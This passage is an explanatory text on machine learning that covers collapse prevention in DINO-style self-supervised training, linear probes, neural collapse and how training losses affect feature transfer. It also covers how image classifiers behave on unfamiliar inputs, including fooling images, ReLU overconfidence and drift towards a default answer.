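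DINO prevents this with two operations on the teacher's output, centring and sharpening. Centring subtracts a running average of the teacher's logits. If the teacher returned (5, 0, 0) for every photograph, the average would approach (5, 0, 0), and subtracting it would leave (0, 0, 0), so no unit would dominate. Centring alone would push the network towards equal shares, so sharpening counteracts it by dividing the teacher's logits by a lower temperature than the student's. With centred logits of (0.1, 0, 0), a temperature of 0.04 gives the first unit a share of 0.86, while the student's temperature of 0.1 gives it 0.58. Small differences between units therefore grow during training.

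Caron and colleagues removed each operation in turn, and the network collapsed both times, once in each of the two ways. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) also reports that DINO collapses without centring, and that its average output vector rapidly grows longer.

Accuracy also depends on how quickly the teacher changes. When Caron and colleagues used an exact copy of the student as the teacher, accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 0.1%, no better than chance. Using a copy from the previous pass through the data gave 66.6%, and using the moving average gave 72.8%. DINOv3 keeps the moving average but replaces centring with a procedure that balances the units' total shares across a batch, and adds a small penalty that spreads the features out.

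*LeJEPA* (2025) proposes a method without a separate teacher. Its loss pushes the features towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. A constant output would be a single point instead of a cloud, so the paper claims the method eliminates collapse by design. Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the features don't reach this target in practice. They argue that the target is too strict, because making the features of two views similar ties a feature vector's length to its direction, while length and direction are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Their replacement drops this independence requirement and matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. This counts against LeJEPA's theory more than against its protection from collapse, since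 features can miss the Gaussian shape and still be far from constant.

### Adding names to the features

An encoder trained in any of these ways returns features rather than names. To get named answers, developers usually use a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, add a last layer with one output per label, and train only this layer on labelled examples. For DINOv3, which has 4,096 features, a layer for the 1,000 ImageNet classes needs about 4.1 million weights, compared with 6.7 billion in the encoder.

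The label list then restricts the answers as in any classifier, even if the encoder learned from millions of photographs of things not on the list.

The list of labels is easy to replace, however. According to *CanViT* (2026), Meta released an ImageNet layer only for the largest DINOv3 model, so anyone who wants ImageNet labels from the smaller vision transformers has to train one. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) kept the largest encoder frozen and trained a head of about 2.1 million weights to recognise findings on chest X-rays.

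A nearest-neighbour rule gives named answers without training any weights. A program stores the features of labelled photographs, finds the photographs whose features are most similar to those of a new one, and returns the label that gets the most votes from these neighbours. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) uses the ten nearest neighbours in the ImageNet training set, measured by cosine similarity. Caron and colleagues used twenty, with weighted votes.

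With this rule, a developer can add "aeroplane" to the list by storing a few labelled photographs of aeroplanes. Until then, the rule can only label an aeroplane "cat", "dog" or "truck", because all the stored photographs have one of those labels.

The same encoder can also be used with several lists of labels. In their speech experiments, van den Oord and colleagues trained one linear classifier to recognise speech sounds and another to recognise speakers, both on the same features. The table compares these classifiers with networks trained entirely on labels and with classifiers trained on features from an untrained encoder.

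| Label list | Untrained encoder (%) | Contrastive features (%) | Trained entirely on labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 speech sounds | 27.6 | 64.6 | 74.6 |
| 251 speakers | 1.9 | 97.4 | 98.5 |

A linear probe can score low even when the features contain the information needed to classify the inputs. When van den Oord and colleagues added one hidden layer to the classifier for speech sounds, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 72.5%. *DINOv2* (2023) likewise notes that classes may not be linearly separable, and uses a linear probe mainly because it is simple and reproducible.

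A more powerful classifier has the opposite problem, because it can do well even with poor features. Gidaris and colleagues trained a block of convolutional layers on top of their frozen rotation network and reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same block on top of an untrained network still reached 72.5%, so the score with an untrained network is an important comparison.

### How well frozen features perform

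Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with earlier self-supervised models by training linear probes on their frozen features. The first three columns of results come from probes trained on ImageNet. ReaL has improved labels for the ImageNet test pictures, and ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult photographs. The last column comes from separate probes trained to identify about 10,000 species of plants and animals.

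| Model | ImageNet (%) | ReaL (%) | ObjectNet (%) | iNaturalist 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 84.8 | 89.2 | 54.5 | 70.6 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 88.6 | 69.7 | 74.1 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 66.4 | 86.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 90.4 | 79.0 | 89.8 |

DINOv3 is ahead on all four tests, most clearly on the difficult photographs. Its ImageNet score is about one point below the best listed results for encoders trained on labels or captions.

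People's categories still influenced these features through the choice of training pictures. Siméoni and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs alone in 10% of steps, without using their labels, and searched a large collection for pictures similar to those in other benchmark datasets. In a shorter training run, a model trained on the selected mixture scored 87.0% on iNaturalist, compared with 70.1% for one trained on unselected pictures. The gain on ImageNet was smaller, from 84.8% to 87.2%. Yang and colleagues criticise this kind of selection because it may make a model fragile on pictures unlike those in the benchmarks.

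Masked autoencoders usually do worse when the encoder stays frozen. In tests by Fuller and colleagues, a linear probe on a masked autoencoder reached 65.0% on ImageNet. Caron and colleagues had reached 78.2% with DINO and an encoder of the same size. After the whole encoder was trained further on labels, the two methods were almost equal, at 83.0% and 82.8%. The masked autoencoder was therefore a good starting point for learning the ImageNet classes, even though a linear layer couldn't use its original features to separate those classes well.

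Fuller and colleagues changed the masked autoencoder so that the decoder sometimes receives a summary of a different view of the same photograph. This raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet by 4.2 points but lowered the linear probe's accuracy from 65.0% to 63.9%, so the ranking of two encoders can depend on the method used to read out their answers.

Pixio, which learns only by predicting pixels, does particularly well when the answer is a quantity. Yang and colleagues kept its encoder frozen and trained a decoder on top to estimate the distance to each point in photographs of rooms. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.268 metres, compared with 0.320 for a somewhat larger DINOv3 model. With a linear regression layer instead of the decoder, the error was 0.366 metres for Pixio and 0.559 for DINOv3.

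## What training with labels keeps and discards

A linear probe adds a list of labels after the encoder has finished training. In ordinary supervised training, the list is there from the start, so it influences the features as well as the final answer. The encoder learns to separate the listed classes, and other differences between photographs affect the loss only if they make those classes easier or harder to separate.

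### Differences that don't affect the loss

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks has a feature that is high for poodles and low for labradors. The classifier should label both breeds "dog". If all three classes give the feature the same weight, it shifts all three logits equally. This doesn't change the softmax output, so the loss does nothing to strengthen or preserve the feature. If the weights differ, the feature might push labradors towards "truck", and training then tends to remove that effect.

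The answer depends only on the differences between the three logits, and only two of those differences are independent. With 512 features, the features can therefore change in at least 510 independent directions without affecting the answer. Information about breeds could remain in those directions as a by-product of other learning, though only experiments can show how much.

### Neural collapse

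Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had almost stopped making errors on their training photographs. As the loss continued to fall, four things happened:

1. The features of all the training photographs in a class moved towards a single point, the class centre.
2. The centres approached equal distances from their overall mean, with equal and maximal angles between them.
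3. The last layer's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's centre.
4. The network's answer came to match the class with the nearest centre.

In neural collapse, the features of each class gather at a separate point. This differs from collapse in self-supervised learning, where every input gets the same features.

The angle follows from the symmetry. Draw an arrow of length 1 from the overall mean towards each of the K centres. The arrows add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, and setting this to zero gives

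c = −1/(K − 1)

For K = 3, the cosine between any two centres is −1/2 and the angle is 120°, so the centres form an equilateral triangle. We can put "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "truck" at (−0.5, −0.87). If the last layer's weights are four times these vectors, a cat's logits are 4, −2 and −2, and the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.995. The dog centre is as far from the cat centre as from the truck centre, although dogs look much more like cats than trucks. With full collapse, every poodle and labrador in the training set would have identical features, and no probe could tell them apart. For 1,000 classes, the angle between centres is just over 90°.

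Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three types on seven collections of photographs, with equal numbers per class and no altered copies of the photographs. They used cross-entropy and weight decay, and made 300 or 350 passes through the data. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points after the networks first fitted their training photographs, and they count this gain among the benefits of training this long. But on ImageNet, two of the three networks lost accuracy, and one fell from 65.0% to 62.4%.

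Collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the characteristics of collapse appear before the training error reaches zero. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test photographs as on its training photographs. The features of new dog photographs can therefore still vary.

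Most early proofs of neural collapse treated the features as free variables that training could place anywhere, whatever the photographs looked like. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) gives the first proof for networks trained from end to end. The proof requires weight decay, a wide first layer and at least two linear layers at the end. The full result also requires a solution that is nearly optimal or stable under large learning rates. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to residual networks and transformers. Its optimality result describes the weights with the lowest loss but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

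### Classes that the encoder has never seen

*CrossTransformers* (Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman, 2020) studied how training with labels affects a network's handling of new classes. It uses the term "supervision collapse" for a network's loss of any information that its training task doesn't require.

They started with Prototypical Nets, a method that averages the features of a few labelled photographs from each new class and assigns other photographs to the nearest average. After training on 712 ImageNet classes, these networks reached about 50% accuracy on held-out ImageNet classes, where chance was about 5%. An equivalent classifier trained on the held-out classes reached about 84%. Some gap is expected with any encoder, because the second classifier had seen many more examples of the test classes.

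Doersch and colleagues took photographs from classes the network had not seen in training and searched for each one's nine nearest neighbours among both seen and unseen classes. Only 5% of these neighbours came from the right class, and many of the wrong ones came from a single training class. A photograph of a bassoon was close to photographs of letter openers, and one of a screw was close to photographs of buckeyes (large brown seeds), both singly and in piles. They suggest that the network had learned patterns that group each training class tightly, then overemphasised those patterns in unfamiliar objects.

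ImageNet puts all commercial aeroplanes in one class, so a network trained on its labels gains nothing by distinguishing one type of airliner from another. To preserve such differences, Doersch and colleagues treated every photograph as its own class in half of the training rounds, as in contrastive learning. Accuracy on a collection of aircraft types rose from 56.5% to 58.0%, and accuracy on handwritten characters rose from 49.9% to 68.5%. But accuracy on fungi fell slightly, and with a different way of normalising the features, accuracy on birds fell from 71.7% to 60.9%.

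A new architecture helped much more with aircraft. It compares matching parts of photographs, such as one engine with another, instead of one summary vector per photograph. Its accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 51.6% for the paper's version of Prototypical Nets, although both learned from the same class labels. The additional rounds raised the new architecture's accuracy to 82.1%. The labels alone therefore can't explain most of what the first network failed to distinguish.

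### Better accuracy, less useful features

The choice of loss also affects how much information the network keeps. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses. They then froze each encoder and trained linear classifiers on its features for eight other datasets.

They also measured class separation, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between photographs of the same class to the average distance between photographs in general. It is 1 if the photographs in each class all collapse to a single point. The table gives percentage accuracies for six of the losses. Label smoothing makes the training targets less extreme, the logit penalty discourages large logits, and cosine softmax computes logits from the angles between features and weights.

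| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | CIFAR-100 | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.35 | 76.9 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoids | 77.9 | 0.43 | 75.7 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.60 | 72.3 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 71.3 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 56.3 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

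The ordinary softmax had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but gave the best features for most other collections. Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). Softmax did not give the best features for Pets, which is consistent with this pattern because 25 of the 37 cat and dog breeds in Pets are also ImageNet classes. Sigmoids can help a classifier give low scores to unfamiliar pictures, but here they lowered accuracy on cars by about four points.

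The nine losses differ in more than class separation, so comparing them can't show that separation is what matters. Kornblith and colleagues therefore took the cosine softmax and changed only its temperature, the number that divides the cosines. As the temperature rose from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%, while class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. At a temperature of 0.01, ImageNet accuracy was lower, at 74.9%, but accuracy on cars was higher, at 62.9%.

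Most of the damage to the features occurs near the output. The networks' earlier layers were very similar whichever loss function was used, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the layers. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the whole network further on cars, accuracy was between 91.2% and 91.8% for all nine loss functions, including squared error. As with the masked autoencoder, networks with weak frozen features still performed well after further training.

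Separation can also be an advantage. When Kornblith and colleagues used encoders to relearn the ImageNet classes from 40,000 photographs, the encoders with greater separation did better. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which tight classes can help a system detect unfamiliar inputs but may limit how well its features generalise.

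### The same kind of network with and without labels

Comparisons of supervised and self-supervised encoders often change the training photographs as well as the labels. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares DINOv2 with a supervised vision transformer of the same architecture, measuring how well individual features pick out broad groups of ImageNet classes. The best single feature for dogs had an AUROC of 0.67 in DINOv2 and 0.76 in the supervised network. For cats, 26 features exceeded 0.70 in DINOv2 and 48 did in the supervised network. DINOv2 did slightly better for food, furniture and primates. The paper concludes that training on classes sharpens individual features but doesn't create the underlying organisation. However, the two networks were trained on different photographs. According to *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning* (2025), DINOv2's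 training set came from the web and was selected for similarity to ImageNet, so labels alone may not explain the difference.

*Rethinking Positive Pairs in Contrastive Learning* (2024) compares two contrastive methods. SimCLR pairs each photograph only with another view of itself, while SupCon also pairs photographs that have the same label. The table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy in per cent.

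| Method | Labels in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | None | 85.5 | 61.5 | 14.8 | 51.2 |
| SupCon | ImageNet classes | 84.8 | 60.2 | 30.9 | 53.5 |
| SupCon | Cluster numbers | 79.5 | 55.3 | 17.0 | 43.5 |
| SimLAP | ImageNet classes | 86.3 | 64.6 | 36.7 | 54.3 |

Training with ImageNet's labels lowered accuracy by about one point on the two CIFAR collections and doubled it on cars. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that labels generally make features less transferable. Training on the cluster numbers, which came from running k-means with 1,000 clusters on SimCLR's features, gave worse results on three of the four collections than training without labels. Sorting photographs into fixed groups can therefore discard useful information even when no person chose the groups. SimLAP, the paper's own method, uses ImageNet's labels but also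 learns what photographs from different classes have in common. It did best on all four collections.

With very few labelled photographs, self-supervised training can be more accurate than supervised training even on the listed classes. *Escaping The Big Data Paradigm in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) compares the two approaches on photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The fully supervised networks, with over 21 million weights, were ahead early in training. But a self-supervised encoder with a linear probe of about 39,000 weights ended up clearly more accurate, although both approaches reached a similar training loss. Both used the same label list, so a distinction missing from the labels can't explain the gap. More likely, the supervised networks learned patterns from their few examples that don't recur in new photographs.

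The same self-supervised features can work for several sets of labels without collapsing to a single point for each class. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that the features only need to vary little along the directions that separate classes. If cats and dogs differ along one direction, the features of dogs can vary by breed along another without making dogs harder to tell from cats.

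### A layer to discard after training

In *No Reason for No Supervision* (2022), Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues tested whether supervised encoders could keep more information. They note that self-supervised encoders often transfer better to new tasks than supervised ones trained on the same photographs, but that the best self-supervised encoders are 3% to 5% less accurate on ImageNet.

The researchers trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet's labels using two techniques from self-supervised learning. They trained on several crops of each photograph, and they added a projector, a few extra layers discarded after training, between the encoder and the last layer. The transfer score is the average log odds of accuracy on 13 other datasets. The log odds of an accuracy a are log(a/(1 − a)), so 0 corresponds to 50% and 1 to about 73%.

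| Training | ImageNet (%) | Transfer (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 76.6 | 0.10 |
| With several crops | 79.7 | 0.25 |
| With crops and a projector, one hidden layer | 79.8 | 1.15 |
| With crops and a projector, two hidden layers | 78.6 | 1.31 |
| With crops and a projector, three hidden layers | 77.5 | 1.33 |

The first projector greatly improved transfer without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Deeper projectors improved transfer slightly more but lowered ImageNet accuracy. Many of these supervised networks beat DINO on both measures. Sariyildiz and colleagues suggest that the layer just before the loss tends to produce features with many values close to zero, and that adding a projector makes this happen in the projector instead. The last blocks of the rotation network had the same problem, so the problem isn't specific to labels written by people.

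Each row comes from a single training run, and the baseline may exaggerate the projector's gain. The baseline uses a cosine softmax with a temperature of 0.1, and in tests by Kornblith and colleagues, networks trained with this loss transferred badly, especially at high temperatures. An ordinary softmax may have kept some of the information that the projector adds. The comparison with DINO doesn't depend on this baseline.

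*Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) goes further by limiting how much information the projector can pass on. In a small supervised test on CIFAR-100, this limit raised the accuracy of the encoder's own features from 71.85% to 72.85%.

### Finer lists and captions

If the label list contained "poodle" and "labrador" instead of "dog", the loss would depend on the difference between them. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) tests this with ImageNet-21k, a larger collection whose labels form a hierarchy. Training on the most specific labels gave better results on the 1,000 ImageNet classes than training on broader labels.

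The paper also proves, for a simplified kind of data, that broad labels teach a network only the common features of a class, while specific labels teach it the rarer ones too. A network trained with the label "dog" might rely on a feature that nearly all dogs share and fail on a photograph where that feature is faint or hidden. Finer labels help only if the label hierarchy is meaningful and fits the new task. Dividing dogs by the day of the week they were photographed would add classes but no useful features.

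Captions can contain more detail than a class name. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compares CLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions, and DINO, which uses only the photographs. The two models had the same architecture and trained on the same 10 million pictures. They were about equally robust, but CLIP did much better on specialised collections and reached 74.7% on cars. However, *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) found that caption training didn't improve accuracy with a fixed computing budget and little data, although the features seemed to be organised differently.

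### What self-supervised training discards

Contrastive learning also teaches a network to ignore some differences. If a program randomly changes the colours of two views of an image, the network can match them more easily by ignoring colour, and it may then fail to distinguish a yellow flower from a purple one of the same shape. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that with stronger colour changes, the features held less information about colour and accuracy on flowers and food fell.

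Developers still use these colour changes because they help elsewhere. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, stronger colour changes substantially improved contrastive features on ImageNet but did nothing for supervised networks or made them worse. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) notes that ignoring colour generally helps a network recognise broad kinds of animal but can make it worse at distinguishing kinds of bird or flower. Milder changes can reduce this harm. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) used more realistic colour changes and reports an improvement of 4.01% on a task where colour matters.

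Ignoring these properties may not be the main reason that altered copies help. *Feature Dropout* (2022) observes that developers could remove colour by converting every picture to greyscale, but they usually don't, because many tasks need colour. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) trained large vision transformers on collections of different sizes and found that, with enough data and training, cropping alone gave results similar to those of the full set of alterations. The paper concludes that alterations mainly make up for a shortage of data and make training easier. If so, developers with very large collections can largely avoid losing colour information.

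### Separating the effect of labels from the effect of data

More photographs with the same labels wouldn't make the network preserve the difference between a poodle and a labrador. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) proves for linear models that, with enough labelled examples, supervised training disregards irrelevant features whatever alterations the developers use. This is useful when those features are noise, but the labels determine what counts as irrelevant. Distinctions within a class are therefore lost because of the label list and the loss function, and more examples can make that loss more complete. Finer labels or a projector address the problem directly.

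The range of training photographs has its own effect, even without labels. Besides the mixture described earlier, Siméoni and colleagues tried a selection balanced by a clustering program. Compared with unselected web pictures, it raised accuracy on plant and animal species by about 11 points and the score for finding pictures of the same Paris landmark from 63.3 to 85.2, but it raised ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. A supervised and a self-supervised encoder trained on different collections can therefore differ greatly for reasons unrelated to labels.

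Adding photographs can also make self-supervised features worse. *Position* (2026) reports that DINO's performance fell as its training set grew to include more general scenes without one central object. DINO trains the network to give matching outputs for two crops of the same photograph, even if they show different things, such as a bicycle and a shop window on a street.

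## What a classifier answers when the input is unfamiliar

A classifier for cats, dogs and trucks must give a photograph of an aeroplane one of those three labels. Its softmax outputs for the three could be nearly equal, or one could be close to 1. Researchers have evidence for both. Some have constructed meaningless patterns that a network labels with more than 99% confidence, while others have found that a network's answers move towards a cautious default as its inputs become less familiar. These findings are compatible because the inputs were changed in different ways.

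### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for "fooling images", pictures that a network labels with high confidence although no person would recognise the object in them. They tested LeNet, a small network that recognises the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet, which recognises the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The search imitated evolution. A program stored the best picture found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these pictures, altered it at random and gave the new version to the network. The new version replaced the stored picture for any class in which it scored higher. In some runs the program altered individual pixels, and in others it altered a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces patterns with symmetry and repetition.

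| Network | Pictures | Generations | Median confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Individual pixels | 200 | 99.99 |
| LeNet (digits) | Regular patterns | 200 | 99.99 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Individual pixels | 20,000 | 21.59 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11 |

Changing pixels individually rarely worked on AlexNet, but the search still found pictures for 45 classes with at least 99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also adjusted the pixels directly, using the gradient of a class's softmax output. The resulting pictures were mostly unrecognisable but received 99.99% confidence.

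Their main explanation is that a classifier only has to learn the boundaries between classes. The region it assigns to "truck" can therefore extend far beyond the photographs of trucks in the training set, and the classifier may confidently label a picture deep inside that region "truck", whatever the picture shows.

Retraining with the fooling images as an extra class helped only on ImageNet, where the network's median confidence on new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The network seems to have learned the general style of the patterns, because it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made by the same method in the extra class. On the digits, the search still found fooling images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining.

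Since the program searches for high confidence, a fooling image shows that such pictures exist and are easy to find, but not how confident a network will be about an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane.

### Why confidence can grow without limit

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if someone multiplies an input by a large enough number, such a network will almost always become as confident as one likes. The proof has four steps:

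1. A ReLU network divides the space of all inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, each logit is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant, zₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ.
2. Multiplying the input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them.
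3. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is α(vₖ·x − vⱼ·x) + aₖ − aⱼ. It grows without limit as α increases, unless vₖ·x and vⱼ·x happen to be equal.
4. When one logit is far above all the others, its softmax share approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights vₖ within a region, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

Suppose the weighted sums for a picture are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", and all the constants are zero. Multiplying the input by 10 gives logits of 20, 10 and 1, and the share for "cat" rises from 0.66 to 0.99995. Multiplying the input can also change the label. If the constant for "dog" is 5, the original logits are 2, 6 and 0.1, and "dog" gets 0.98. After multiplication by 10, the logits are 20, 15 and 1, and "cat" gets 0.99. If all logits are divided by a fixed temperature, it just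 takes a larger multiplier to reach the same confidence.

Hein and colleagues checked the prediction by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for the house numbers of SVHN. A training method designed to lower confidence on noise raised the multiplier for CIFAR-10 to 45.3 but didn't remove the effect.

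They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to pictures, because pixel values can't exceed a maximum. But when they cut the multiplied noise back to the permitted range, confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of the resulting pictures. These pictures are unusual. With a multiplier of 8.1, about 88% of the values in evenly distributed noise reach the maximum, so most of the picture is white.

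Some kinds of network do not become highly confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a network whose units respond only near individual training examples gives almost equal shares to all classes when an input is far from every example, because all its units then return values close to zero.

The theorem covers ReLU and similar functions, but many recent models use a smoother function called GELU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3, then tested them far outside this range. The outputs of 14 of the 15 GELU networks grew without limit in both directions. One returned about 1,100 for an input of 200, where the right answer is 40,000. Logits that grow like this would also push a softmax towards certainty, but these networks took a single number as input and had no softmax,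 so the experiment is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

### Drift towards a default answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, as inputs become less familiar, the outputs of networks that take many numbers as input usually approach the best constant answer. This is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

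For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the best constant answer is the frequency of each label in the training data. If 80% of the training photographs show dogs, 10% cats and 10% trucks, answering with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives an average loss of 0.64, compared with 1.10 for an even split. If the classes are equally common, the even split is best.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight collections and tested them on changed inputs:

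| Collection | Training inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | Photographs with artificial damage, such as noise |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Photographs | Sketches and other artistic versions |
| OfficeHome | Product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art |
| Living-17 | Living things | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| Non-living-26 | Objects | Other subclasses of the same classes |
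| Amazon | Product reviews | Misclassified reviews by other users |
| SkinLesionPixels | Images of skin lesions | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace | Faces, labelled with age | Blurred faces |

They trained networks with three different losses. Some were ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Others were trained with squared error to predict the reward for choosing each class or abstaining. The rest predicted a quantity and a standard deviation that expresses uncertainty, and were trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood.

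To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the average probability this classifier gives that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the classifier can't tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. They point out that the score can mislead. A test set containing only white dogs would be easy to distinguish from a varied training set, even one that included many white dogs.

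They measured how far a classifier's shares p were from the default shares q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

This measure is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. They also used it for the networks that returned a standard deviation, and used the mean squared difference for those that predicted rewards. With all three losses, outputs generally moved closer to the default as the OOD score rose.

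The networks with the other two losses provide stronger evidence than a classifier with equally common classes, because shrinking logits would make that classifier split probability evenly even if it had no special tendency towards the best constant answer. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted standard deviations grew, as the best constant answer requires, so a general shrinking of the outputs can't explain the result.

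The Amazon result is weaker evidence. Kang and colleagues kept only reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the change larger. Networks tend to be less confident about their errors even on familiar data, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the default.

The correct answers were still available in all eight collections, so these are cases of covariate shift, unlike the aeroplane, which is a case of semantic shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already found that softmax confidence tends to be lower on OOD inputs, including inputs from other collections, so the drift probably isn't limited to covariate shift.

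### Why the default takes over

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to features that are smaller in magnitude. During training, a layer's weights come to respond mainly to the few directions in which the features of training inputs vary. The features of an unfamiliar input often point in other directions, so the layer responds weakly to them.

Suppose a layer has weights (1, 0). It returns 3 for a dog with features (3, 0.5), but only 0.5 for an aeroplane with features (0.5, 3), even though both inputs are equally far from zero. If the same happens in several layers, the input has little influence on the output, and the constants the layers add determine most of the answer.

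To test this explanation, Kang and colleagues rotated MNIST digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. The more they altered the pictures, the smaller the signals in the later layers became, and the less the features overlapped with the directions the next layer responded to. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, leaving only the constants, the output closely matched the best constant answer. They found similar patterns in an ImageNet network tested on sketches and artistic renderings.

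Their theory covers simplified deep ReLU networks for two classes. It shows that features outside a single direction in any layer can make the final output small. The reason the constants match the best constant answer is less certain. The theory derives a network's constant from the training examples closest to its decision boundary, so the match requires those examples to have roughly the same mixture of labels as the whole training set.

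Kang and colleagues describe two exceptions. They altered MNIST digits with an adversarial method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The altered digits were less familiar than the originals according to the OOD score, but the outputs moved away from the default, and the features grew in every layer.

The other exception involves a network that estimates age from a face. Blurring moved its answers towards the default, but impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, moved them away from it and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, but they didn't test this.

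### Making abstention the default

The drift can be useful if the best constant answer is also the cautious one. Kang and colleagues tested this with a game in which a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong label loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing. Choosing a label gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

The researchers trained a network to predict the points for each action, then chose the action with the highest prediction. On CIFAR-10, always choosing the same class would earn an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points. The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it will abstain.

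On CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, the reward network abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. An ordinary classifier with an "abstain" output almost never used it, because abstaining was never the right answer during its training. Both earned similar rewards on familiar inputs, but the reward network earned increasingly more than the classifier as the inputs became less familiar.

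The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because it had no rule for abstaining when its confidence was low, and Kang and colleagues say that their own method is probably not the best available. Still, their experiment shows that two networks can perform about equally well on familiar inputs and behave very differently on unfamiliar ones, depending on which answer the loss makes the default.

### How both findings can hold

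Overconfidence and drift follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose a classifier has equal constants and the features of a picture produce logits of 2, 1 and 0.1. The table shows the result of multiplying these features by different numbers.

| Multiplier | Logits | Largest share | Divergence from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
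| 10 | 20, 10, 1 | 0.99995 | 1.10 |

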